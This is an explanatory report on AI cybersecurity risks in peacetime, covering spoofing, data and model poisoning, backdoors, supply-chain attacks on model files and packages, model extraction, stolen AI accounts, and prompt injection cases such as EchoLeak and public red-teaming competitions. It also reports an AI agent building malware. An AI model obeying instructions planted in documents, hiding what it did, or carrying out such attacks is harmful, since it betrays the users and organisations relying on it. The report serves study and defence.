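# Cybersecurity threats posed by and to AI systems in peacetime: hacking, data spoofing and accidental escalation

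## What can be attacked, and what counts as escalation

An artificial intelligence (AI) system runs on computers, which attackers can hack like any others. Most AI systems also learn from examples and act on incoming data, so someone who controls the data can mislead the system without breaking into anything. Attackers can also use AI to find and exploit weaknesses in other people's computers. Even without an attacker, an AI system can go wrong and either activate real equipment or do something that a neighbouring state mistakes for a hostile act. All of this can happen in peacetime, which here means any period without armed conflict between the states concerned, even if there is spying, sabotage and considerable tension.

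A coastguard watching a busy strait might use three sources of information. Radar gives each vessel's position and speed, cameras on the headland supply pictures, and the ships broadcast their names and positions by radio. A computer program combines the three sources and labels every contact as a tanker, ferry, fishing boat or naval vessel. An officer looks at the labelled map and decides whether to send a patrol boat.

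### How a learned system works, and how it fails

A programmer could write the labelling program by hand as a set of rules. One rule might mark a vessel as a possible warship if it is longer than a hundred metres, moves faster than twenty-five knots and broadcasts no position. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) call rule-based programs "first wave" AI in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, a study of automation and nuclear risk. Airliner autopilots and nuclear power plants use them. These programs do well in predictable settings but often do badly in new ones, because they can only follow the rules they have.

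A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data. Its core is a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable values called parameters. To train one for the strait, engineers collect thousands of old radar tracks and photographs and label each correctly. The model guesses a label, and a training program measures the error and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This cycle repeats many times. In notation, training adjusts the parameters θ to minimise the average error between the guesses f_θ(x) and the correct labels y over the examples. Engineers then usually freeze the parameters and use the model on vessels that were not among the examples.

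Most of the trouble arises because training improves a model's guesses on the collected examples but doesn't directly limit what the model does elsewhere. *AI and International Security*, a 2023 report by Puscas for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), gives the example of a vision model that was trained on thousands of pictures of ships but may still miss one when the weather changes. Engineers call this brittleness, meaning that a model may perform excellently within a certain range of conditions but fail as soon as conditions fall outside that range.

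A model can also learn a coincidental pattern. Puscas gives the example of an uncrewed ground vehicle that encounters trees close to warehouses and learns to connect the two, although they are unrelated. Similarly, a coastal model might learn that any grey hull at dawn is a naval vessel, because its training pictures came from a month when the navy happened to leave port at dawn.

Models also do not reliably flag unfamiliar inputs. A typical classifier divides its confidence among the labels it has, so it will still label a vessel as a tanker or a ferry when no label covers that type of vessel. In *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, Eckersley (2018) warned that the vision systems of the time could not detect inputs unlike their training data and estimated their own certainty poorly. Puscas notes that some later systems, including large language models, handle unfamiliar material better,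 but adds that this ability creates its own safety problems.

Hand-written software also has faults. In 2007 eight F-22 fighter jets lost navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications when they crossed the international date line. Horowitz and colleagues, who recount the case, think error-free software is unrealistic outside extremely narrow uses. But a programmer can search the code for the instruction that mishandles the date and correct it. A trained model that misclassifies a ferry as a frigate has no such line to correct, because the error is spread across a great many parameters. Developers often have to retrain the model, and Puscas points out that retraining may fix one weakness and leave others open.

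### Hacking, spoofing and jamming

Hacking means gaining access that the owner did not grant. An intruder might get into the strait system with a maintenance engineer's stolen password, or through the firm that supplied the system. The intruder can then copy the model, alter the software so that one smuggler's boat always shows up as a trawler, or shut the system down. Security engineers classify such damage as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and Puscas applies the same categories to AI.

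Spoofing means sending false data that the receiver takes for genuine. The attacker does this from outside the system, for example by using a radio transmitter on the shore to broadcast position reports for a warship that does not exist. Every part of the system then works as designed, and the access logs show no break-in.

Jamming drowns out a signal so that nobody can receive it. A strong transmission on the radar's frequency masks the true echoes, and the officer loses part of the picture. The officer will usually notice this, whereas a good spoof leaves the map on the screen looking complete and orderly. An attacker can also combine the two by jamming the radar, so that the program must rely almost entirely on the position reports, and then falsifying those reports.

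Writers on the subject use these words more loosely. Johnson and Krabill (2020), in *AI, Cyberspace, and Nuclear Weapons*, list spoofing, hacking and jamming together as forms of cyber attack. Horowitz and colleagues count adversarial examples as spoofing. These are inputs that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a trained model gets them wrong. It seems better to treat adversarial examples separately. If a smuggler paints a pattern on a hull and the model labels the boat a ferry, the camera has sent a genuine picture and the model has misread it. Data poisoning is different again, since it corrupts the data a system learns from, possibly months before anyone switches the system on.

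The distinctions matter because different attacks need different defences. Better passwords and prompt software updates make hacking harder but do not stop a false radio message. A system's attack surface, meaning all the points where an attacker can feed it data, read it or change it, is therefore wider than its network connections. For the strait system, it includes the open air in front of the cameras, the radio channels, the supplier's office and the archive of training pictures. Eckersley treated fooling a system and hacking it separately for much the same reason, but warned that defenders would also have to deal with attacks that combine the two.

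### Why peacetime matters

Many of the systems an attacker can reach in peacetime are civilian. Ports, waterworks and electricity grids depend on operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and valves. Eckersley described small computers built into everything from prison gates to car accelerator pedals as particularly hard to protect because they rarely receive automatic security updates, have minimal user interfaces and get little attention. He was referring to the civilian devices that military staff carry and use as well as purely military ones. An attacker who wants to mislead a navy may find the harbour's cameras easier to reach than the navy's own.

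Intent is also hard to judge. Somebody who has copied the coastguard's ship classifier may only want to know how it sorts contacts, or may be preparing to blind it, and the first steps look the same. Johnson and Krabill make this point about cyber operations in general, and add that Chinese analysts appear to regard any intrusion into their country's nuclear command network as highly escalatory, even for espionage alone, while Russian analysts tend to see theirs as more isolated and so safer. Two governments could therefore judge the same kind of intrusion quite differently.

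An officer whose radar screen goes blank in peacetime will first suspect a storm, a damaged cable or last night's software update, and will usually be right, whereas in wartime the same officer would suspect the enemy. This assumption makes a rash response less likely, but it also gives a real attacker more time. Eckersley worried about the delay most where operators sit far from the equipment, since they may take longer to realise that somebody else controls it and have no switch within reach.

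A long quiet period can mislead the owner of a system too. Horowitz and colleagues raise this problem for computer programs that advise leaders on whether a nuclear attack is coming. Leaders may come to trust such a program because it performs adequately in peacetime, but nobody has tested it on the run-up to a surprise nuclear attack, because no data exist on what that looks like. The strait system has a milder version of the problem. Ten years of labelling ferries and trawlers correctly is weak evidence that it will label ships correctly in the week when a neighbour's whole fleet puts to sea.

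### Three kinds of escalation

Escalation is an increase in the scope or intensity of a confrontation between states. It happens when one state crosses a threshold that matters to another, and such thresholds exist mainly in people's minds. The standard division of escalation into three mechanisms (deliberate, accidental and inadvertent) comes from *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 book by Forrest Morgan and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Horowitz and colleagues draw on the book in their account of the unintended kinds.

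- **Deliberate escalation:** a state knowingly crosses a threshold, to send a signal or to gain something. In 1917 Germany resumed sinking merchant ships without warning, neutral ones included, although its leaders knew that this might bring the United States into the war.
- **Accidental escalation:** a state commits a hostile-looking act that it did not intend to commit. Horowitz and colleagues give technical malfunction, human error and incomplete control over one's own forces as causes. Puscas offers a hypothetical case: a surveillance drone near a disputed border steers partly by camera, as a safeguard against false or jammed satellite signals. The vision software fails over a cluttered landscape of mountains, lakes and villages, and the drone flies into the neighbour's airspace at a tense moment.
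- **Inadvertent escalation:** a state acts on purpose but crosses another state's red line without knowing it. During NATO's air campaign in Bosnia in 1995, planners chose cruise missiles for one strike on an air-defence target, purely because they suited the job. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders had not seen the alliance use such missiles in that conflict before, and took the strike for a major step up.

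Spoofing is hard to fit into this scheme. Suppose that false position reports show a foreign warship in the strait, the officer orders a warning shot, and the shell passes over a neighbour's ferry. The officer meant to fire, but nobody meant the shell to go near a ferry. Johnson and Krabill treat a similar case, in which a deceived weapon system takes an airliner for a military target, as accidental. That label suits the mistake about the target but fits rather badly with the deliberate decision to shoot. Puscas allows that intentional and unintentional escalation are not always mutually exclusive. The label hardly matters at first to the neighbour, which has seen only a shell splash and faces the problem of attribution, or working out who sent the false data or carried out the intrusion.

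An error in a machine also isn't escalation until somebody or something acts on it. In 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system reported with its highest level of confidence that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, put the chance of a real attack at about even. He reported a malfunction to his superiors, and the false alarm led to no escalation.

Sceptics can point to a long record in which accidents have not led to war. Horowitz and colleagues know of no accidental war. *Wars Are Not Accidents* argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. Puscas likewise notes that leaders under great tension have mostly looked for a way out. The record on smaller incidents is more mixed. Horowitz and colleagues write that unintended escalation has happened, but also that accidents have raised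 tensions many times without leading to escalation. These two statements are consistent only if the past escalations were inadvertent, meaning that somebody chose to act but misjudged the other side. On that reading, misjudgement has so far been a larger danger than malfunction. But the record comes largely from confrontations in which people had time to think, so it is a weaker guide to systems that act before anyone can intervene.

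### How the three concerns came together

In 2023 Puscas complained that each technical community studied the risks in its own field and that nobody had a framework to connect them. Attempts to build one go back at least to 2018. In June of that year, after thousands of its employees had called on it to stop, Google announced that it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, which supplied AI to the American military drone programme. In August the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights organisation, published a white paper by Eckersley, addressed mainly to the defence community.

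Eckersley set out four dangers. Attackers can fool learned systems, and they can hack them. Systems that learn by trial and error behave unpredictably outside the conditions of their training. And automated systems on opposing sides may react to one another until a conflict starts by accident. He had no military example of this last danger and reasoned from civilian ones, among them the sudden stock market crash of 2010, to which automated trading contributed, and the Mirai malware of 2016, which took over video cameras and home routers and knocked large internet services offline for about two hours at a time. He observed that people generally recover from failures in finance and communications but may not recover from one that involves weapons. These examples show only that tightly linked automatic systems can escape their owners' control, not how often military ones would. He also remarked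 that in peacetime the United States and Russia each have an interest in the reliability of the other's autonomous weapons, since either side could be harmed if the other's weapons behaved unexpectedly.

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green turned to nuclear weapons a year later. They thought cautious military bureaucracies were unlikely to rush machine-learning systems into nuclear operations, and expected states that fear losing their ability to strike back to be the most willing to adopt risky automation. Johnson and Krabill then focused on cyber attack. They described three ways AI and cybersecurity intersect: more physical machines are vulnerable to hacking, spoofing and data poisoning; an attack on an AI system can expose its algorithms and data; and attackers who use AI can work faster and on a larger scale. Their escalation scenarios were fictional, and they conceded that AI's effect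 on nuclear security was still largely theoretical in 2020.

Puscas's taxonomy draws on both lines of work. She cites Eckersley's point that drones that share code may share a weakness, so an attacker who can seize one may be able to seize them all, and she cites a later article by Johnson on how escalation works. One half of the taxonomy covers the technology: unintended failures, deliberate attacks, and operators who trust a machine too much or too little. The other half covers effects on international security, including miscalculation, escalation and the spread of weapons. She wrote it as groundwork for confidence-building measures, the steps states take to reduce mistrust and ambiguity between them, so she focuses largely on the links between the two halves. For example, a fault in a drone's vision software could lead to a dispute over airspace.

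## How adding AI to a system gives attackers new ways in

Before the strait system can label its first ship, engineers have to collect pictures, train a model on them, save the model as a file, connect it to the officer's screen and install everything on a computer. An attacker can interfere at any of these stages. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2, gives the usual names for these attacks and sorts them by stage and by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. For a ship classifier, the possible goals are an availability breakdown (it stops working when people need it), an integrity violation (it gives the answers the attacker wants) and a privacy compromise (it leaks information about its training data or the model itself). For systems that generate text, images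 or code, the taxonomy adds misuse, where someone gets round the limits a developer has set. Ordinary attacks on the underlying computers are covered by older taxonomies, but real intruders combine both kinds of attack.

### From the picture archive to the finished model

An attacker who can read the archive of training pictures learns which ships the coastguard has photographed and in what weather, and can guess which ones the model will mislabel. Being able to add or relabel pictures allows data poisoning. Passwords, access logs and backups protect an archive on the coastguard's own machines, but they help much less with pictures that engineers gathered from public websites, because an attacker can post pictures there without breaking in.

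Training also needs software, most of which outsiders write. An attacker with what Vassilev and colleagues call source code control can alter that software, such as the random-number generator or a third-party library. A coastguard that pays a contractor with larger computers to train its model gives the contractor the same power. Attackers can also exploit federated learning, in which several coastguards train one model together without pooling their pictures. Each partner sends parameter changes to a central server, and a dishonest partner can send changes that plant a backdoor, meaning learned behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears. NIST calls this model poisoning. Code review and checks on suppliers help against altered software, but a malicious parameter change is harder to spot because it is a long list of numbers that looks much like a legitimate one.

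The finished model is a file of parameters, also called weights. A thief who copies the file can test the model on his own computers as often as he likes, with nobody logging the attempts, until he finds a hull pattern that fools it. Attacks that use such full knowledge of a model are called white-box attacks. An intruder who can overwrite the file can swap in a model with a backdoor. Encryption and access controls make both theft and replacement harder. The owner can also compute a short fingerprint of the file and check later that it still matches. This reveals any change made after the fingerprint was computed, but not corruption that was already present when the supplier delivered the model.

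### Queries, tools and computers

Suppose the coastguard gives shipping companies query access to the classifier by letting them submit pictures through a website. A customer can then try altered pictures until the model mislabels one (an adversarial example), or send inputs that take unusually long to process, which NIST calls an energy-latency attack. A customer can also use the model's answers to work out whether a particular picture was in the training data, which is called membership inference. A foreign navy might learn this way that the coastguard had photographed one of its ships. Logins and limits on the number of requests slow these attacks down, but each request looks like normal use.

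The coastguard might also add an agent, an AI model that acts through tools, to read incident reports and send messages to patrol boats. An attacker can then try prompt injection, hiding instructions in a report for the model to follow. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* describes a cruder attack, in which a North Korean group altered a settings file for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. When the user next started the assistant, it downloaded malware that gave the group continuing access. An owner can guard settings files like any other files. Giving an agent as few permissions as possible limits the damage it can do if misled, but doesn't stop anyone from misleading it.

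AI systems depend on processors, cloud accounts, electricity and cooling. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) lists ways to attack this infrastructure: interrupting the supply of specialised chips, sabotaging a data centre's power or cooling water, and damaging undersea cables. Guards, spare generators and a second site protect AI systems much as they protect any other computer system.

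### Model files and shared packages

Few organisations build all of this themselves. Most download a trained model from a public site such as Hugging Face and software packages from an index such as PyPI, which serves Python programmers. An attacker who corrupts one popular download may reach thousands of organisations at once.

Some model file formats can carry code as well as the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute its output. Python's older "pickle" format, for example, can include instructions that run as soon as a program opens the file. Newer formats avoid this, but the files that accompany the weights can still cause code to run. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case that the security firm JFrog found in November 2026. A new account published a supposed version of Llama, a well-known open model, with a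 password-stealing program in place of the weights. A settings file directed the loading software to Python files that the attacker had supplied. Anyone who loaded the model with the "trust remote code" option switched on would have run the malware before the software read any weights. The attacker was an AI agent, and when it tested its work it stole and published its own operator's keys. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that the malware had reached a real victim.

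Simple impersonation has worked too. In spring 2026 someone copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal details from text, and added a script that fetched malware. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, but notes that the attackers may have inflated the number to make the model look trustworthy.

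The research group malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). That is about one repository in 650,000, although a scan finds only the techniques it checks for. All five models abused the chat template, a small script inside the model file that shapes every prompt. In two of them, the attacker had added a remote-control program after the last parameter, where normal software never reads, and the template made the model begin every reply with a command to unpack and run it. The other three contained instructions for coding agents to download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is".

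### One compromise hour by hour: LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a free Python package that passes requests from a company's software to whichever AI provider the company uses. It therefore often runs where the company keeps its API keys, the secret strings that identify a paying customer to an AI service. In March 2026 a group called TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM through Trivy, a tool that LiteLLM's automated release process used to check software for weaknesses. TeamPCP had already compromised Trivy and used it to steal the password that let LiteLLM's maintainer publish on PyPI. LM Market Cap's *LiteLLM PyPI Supply Chain Attack* (2026) dates the Trivy compromise to 28 February.

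The remaining events happened on 24 March. The first time below is the start of the risk period that LiteLLM announced, as reported in VPNCentral's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials*. The other times come from Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*. All times are in universal time.

- **10:39:** From this point, anyone who installed or upgraded LiteLLM might have received a malicious version.
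- **10:52:** The attackers published a second bad version, 1.82.8. It included a file that Python runs every time it starts, even if the user never opens LiteLLM.
- **11:48:** Researchers at the company FutureSearch discovered the malware, because a mistake in it launched endless copies and crashed their machine.
- **12:44:** The attackers flooded the public warning with spam and used the maintainers' own accounts to close it as "not planned".
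- **13:38:** PyPI blocked all further downloads.

The malware collected passwords and keys for cloud services, databases and remote machines and sent them to an outside server. It also spread through clusters of linked servers (The Decoder, *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware*). The next day NHS England (2026) told health organisations to check for the two versions and report any sign of compromise immediately. LiteLLM published a clean version through a rebuilt release process on 30 March.

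The number of victims is hard to estimate. Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON* puts normal traffic at about 3.4 million downloads a day, which would mean roughly 425,000 in the three hours the malicious versions were available. But many of those downloads would have been automated requests for older versions, so the number of victims was probably much lower. LiteLLM said that customers who ran its official packaged image were not affected, because that image uses exact versions of its components rather than the latest ones. The malicious versions might have stayed up far longer if the malware had not crashed a researcher's computer.

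The two bad versions had no matching release in LiteLLM's public source code, so a careful user could have spotted them. In May 2026 TeamPCP got round that kind of check by stealing release credentials from several projects, including the French AI developer Mistral AI, and publishing infected packages through the projects' own release systems. As a result the packages carried valid digital signatures, according to Xakep's *Код червя Shai-Hulud опубликовали на GitHub* (2026). Security companies' counts of infected packages ranged from 160 to more than 400. Mistral said that its main code repositories and user data were safe.

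The infected Mistral package did not run on machines set to Russian. On machines linked to Israel or Iran, it had a one-in-six chance of trying to delete every file. The group behind it was also offering stolen Mistral files for $25,000. A ministry that lost its records this way could easily suspect a hostile state.

### Copying a model through its answers

NIST uses the term model extraction for attempts to learn about a model itself, and sometimes ordinary questions are enough. Suppose the strait system gives each vessel a suspicion score by multiplying each of d features by a fixed weight and adding a constant, the intercept:

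f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

The thief first submits a vessel whose features are all zero, and the answer is b. Next he submits one with the first feature set to 1 and the rest at zero. The answer is w₁ + b, so he subtracts b to get w₁. He repeats this for each remaining feature, so he recovers the whole model of d features from d + 1 exact answers. Fewer answers aren't enough, because d equations in d + 1 unknowns always leave more than one model that fits.

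A linear model might score vessels on length in metres and speed in knots, and raise an alert for any score above zero. A vessel with zero length and zero speed scores −3. A stationary 100-metre ship scores −1, so each metre adds 0.02. A vessel of zero length at 10 knots scores −2, so each knot adds 0.1. From these three answers, the owner of a 100-metre smuggling ship can calculate that it will raise no alert at 10 knots or below. If the service rejects absurd inputs such as a ship of zero length, three realistic vessels will work, provided that the three resulting equations are independent. If the service returns rounded scores, or only "alert" or "no alert", each answer reveals less and the thief needs more queries.

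This method is hard to use on large neural networks because they have billions of parameters, the equations are not linear, and a chatbot usually returns text rather than exact numbers. Even with perfect answers, an attacker could not determine the original parameters, because swapping two internal units along with their connections leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

But a competitor may not need the parameters. In distillation, someone collects many questions and answers from one model and trains another to answer in the same way. FIR Risk's *Same AI, Different Mission* cites the February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) for a figure of more than 100,000 prompts for model extraction. That is far too few to recover billions of parameters, but it could be enough to imitate a particular skill. The imitation will be least reliable on kinds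 of questions that the copier never asked the original model.

A military classifier with no public website is less exposed. A rival could still sail different ships past its sensors and note which ones bring out a patrol boat, but each voyage would give only one yes-or-no answer.

### Stolen AI accounts

Thieves can also skip the copying and use somebody else's account. The security firm Sysdig named this "LLMjacking" in 2024, after the large language models (LLMs) that the thieves hijack. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November with Google's incident-response arm Mandiant, covers cases from finance, retail, technology and transport. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that in some of these cases the victim's bill grew by more than $100,000 in a day, and that the largest reached $1 million.

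Thieves usually get into a victim's AI services with a stolen cloud password or an API key that a programmer has left in public code. One group tested its keys with requests too small to set off the owner's alarms. In several cases the victim had switched its AI services off, and the intruders switched them on. The intruders then sold the access to resellers that Google calls "LLM Mixers". One of these, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. One of its suppliers made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges.

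An intruder who hijacks a company's AI account may do worse than run up its bill. @IT's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* describes an intruder who used a stolen access token to enter a company's Google cloud account, switched on Google's Gemini model and installed LiteLLM. The intruder then searched the company's databases for more passwords and ran AI on the company's data, all at the company's expense. If thieves use such an account to attack a third party, the evidence points first to the account's owner, which makes attribution harder.

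Jamie Collier, an adviser at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said his team saw only a handful of these incidents at the start of 2026 and now sees a whole criminal economy, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*. Google sells cloud security and mainly sees the victims who call for help, so his account is good evidence that the trade exists but weak evidence of its size. The familiar defences are to replace exposed keys, cap spending, and set an alarm for any AI service that someone turns on unexpectedly.

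### Are these weaknesses new?

Kunertova, writing for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argues that military AI brings no new kinds of vulnerability. She thinks the consequences are worse, however, because an alliance that relies on AI to see, decide and act loses more when someone interferes with the AI. Saltini (2024), in *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, argues that military AI systems are open to attack in ways that traditional military platforms are not. She points out that an attacker often needs less skill and money than the people who built the system, and that making a model more robust often reduces its performance and may create other weaknesses. She concedes that attacks on availability, such as ransomware, are not unique to AI.

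Most of the incidents above support Kunertova. TeamPCP could have used the same methods on a package for drawing charts, and account thieves ran cryptocurrency software on stolen cloud accounts before they turned to AI. The experts she consulted ranked people as the most vulnerable part of an AI system, ahead of data and algorithms, with computing power last. This ranking is opinion from interviews and one workshop, but it fits one group in Google's November report, which set up a fake sign-up page and tricked AI users into pasting in their access tokens.

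However, known incidents are a biased sample. A company will notice a million-dollar bill, but it may never notice a backdoor in its classifier or a customer who has copied the classifier. It is therefore worth asking which weaknesses remain at each stage after the owner has made the usual fixes.

| Stage | Older counterpart | What the usual repairs leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Feeding false reports to an intelligence service | Deleting the bad examples doesn't remove what the model learned from them |
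| Training | A dishonest contractor | Harmful behaviour may sit in parameters that no reviewer can read |
| Model file | An infected program | Scanners can find known malicious code, but not reliably a backdoor in the weights |
| Queries | Camouflage and reverse engineering | Permitted questions still leak information, and altered pictures may still fool the model |
| Connected tools | A booby-trapped email attachment | A model may obey text that contains no malicious code |
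| Computers | Theft and sabotage | Little that is specific to AI |

Every stage has an older counterpart, so Kunertova is right that the attackers' basic ideas are old. But she suggests that, in the scenario she considers most plausible, disciplined cyber hygiene and a resilient power supply can manage the risks. This seems too optimistic for the first five stages. Vassilev and colleagues report that the widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that cryptography often has, and that most defences are used because they appear to work in practice. This supports Saltini less than it seems to, since most ordinary software lacks such proofs too. The difficulty of repair matters more, because the owner of a corrupted model may have to retrain it on data that might also be corrupt.

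Kunertova expects complex AI systems to make it hard to tell foreign interference from a malfunction. If the strait system suddenly began to label frigates as ferries, the coastguard could change every password and still not know whether a neighbouring state had interfered or the system had malfunctioned.

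## Hidden instructions that redirect AI agents

Prompt injection, such as an instruction hidden in a coastguard incident report, works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it processes in the same form.

The developer writes standing instructions that describe the agent's job, tools and limits. The user types a request. The software then adds outside text, such as an email, a web page or a manual. Before the model sees any of this, a small program cuts it all into tokens (words or pieces of words) and joins them into one sequence. If s stands for the developer's instructions, u for the user's request and d for the outside text, the model computes

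P(next token | s, u, d)

The software picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the calculation again. When the output matches the agreed format for a tool call, ordinary software carries out the call.

Developers put markers between the system prompt, the user's request and the outside data the agent reads, and train the model to prioritize them in that order. But the markers are tokens like any others, and the training only changes the probabilities of the model's outputs. No step in the calculation prevents a word in the outside data from changing which tool the agent calls.

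Hidden instructions resemble SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the form's contents so that the database never runs the contents. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) against expecting the same fix for language models, which have no separate channel for data.

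In direct prompt injection, the user types the instruction, perhaps to make a customer-service bot break its rules. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker without access to the agent plants the instruction in something the agent will read later. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the CV. Indirect injection is the greater worry for infrastructure because the user is the victim and has no reason to suspect anything.

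### A supplier's manual at a water utility

Suppose a water utility gives its technicians an AI maintenance assistant. A supplier's pump manual contains an instruction, in tiny type, for any AI system that reads it to order a spare filter.

1. A technician asks the assistant how often to grease the pump's bearings.
2. The assistant searches the utility's documents and adds the text of the manual to its input.
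3. The model finds the greasing interval, but the extra sentence also makes it more likely to produce a tool call that orders a filter.
4. If it does, the purchasing software places the order, because the assistant has permission to buy parts.
5. The technician reads a correct answer about grease and sees nothing about a filter.

Here the utility loses only the price of a filter. The possible damage depends on which private data the assistant can reach, whose text it reads and what it can do. An assistant that can only read manuals and answer questions could at worst give a wrong answer. If it can also read the plant's network diagrams, it could leak them, provided it has some way to send data out. If it can change pump settings, an attacker could cause harm without any private data. If it reads only what the utility's own engineers have written, an outsider would have to break in to plant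 instructions. David C suggests estimating the damage bluntly, by assuming that the attacker can use the agent's tools directly.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025 researchers at the firm Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email, which the employee doesn't need to click on. When the employee later asks Copilot about something confidential, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal files. Hidden instructions in the email make Copilot write its answer so that the employee's own software sends confidential details to the attacker's server when it displays the answer. The instructions also include an order not to mention the email.

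The researchers had to get past a classifier that looked for injected instructions, a filter for outside links, and a list limiting which web addresses the display could contact. Copilot had little power to act and could not send an email by itself, but the attack only needed it to display an answer.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim published its findings in June. Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. The flaw was in a real product, but Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, found in February 2024 and fixed that July, in which the victim still had to click a link.

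ShadowLeak was a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. Hidden text in an email could make the feature send inbox data out through OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have found no trace of the theft on its own computers. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and again there was no evidence of a campaign against real victims.

There are signs that attackers now use the technique, though the evidence comes from Ox Security, a company that sells protection. Between July and October 2026, it examined 542,207 open-source components, including MCP servers, which connect agents to tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that the company found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of the MCP servers it had flagged. That figure covers only servers that already looked suspicious, so it doesn't show how common malicious servers are.

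### What happens when hundreds of people try

Public competitions give better numbers. In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI offered $171,800 in prizes to members of the public who attacked 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000, or about 3.4%, succeeded. Attackers got every model to commit every type of violation they were aiming for, and more capable models were not reliably safer. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. For forbidden actions, such as misusing a tool, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. Participants chose their own methods, so this isn't a controlled comparison of the two kinds of attack.

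A later competition counted only indirect attacks, and in almost every scenario the attack had to stay hidden. In one scenario, the attack had to make an agent sorting email mark a notice about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose in proportion to attempts throughout, so the participants showed no sign of running out of ideas. They could read the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, and few real attackers would have that information. But each attempt was limited to one turn, while a real attacker might see how the agent responds to one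 document and then send another.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against users who try to extract harmful content, and adapted their attacks to each. In one method, a program proposed wordings, scored the results and revised the wordings. Most of the defences had originally been reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

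Two of the defences, which mark the trusted text or repeat the user's request after the outside text, had let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks but let through over 95% of the adapted ones. For a model trained to resist injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. On a selected subset of cases, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while human competitors found at least one working attack in every case.

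These attackers had plenty of computing power and, when attacking filters, could see the filter's confidence score. A criminal who gets one email into one inbox has neither advantage, but a foreign intelligence service that obtains the same software could have both. In peacetime, it also has months to practice.

### Developers' figures for 2026

Some developers now publish success rates for repeated attacks. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) quotes Anthropic's results on a benchmark that, according to TechFeed, contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions in early 2026. Two older sets of results help show the effect of repeating attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark,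 and VentureBeat took the other set from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6.

| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,130 attacks | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | Schneier |
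| Claude Opus 5 | 1,130 attacks | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | Schneier |
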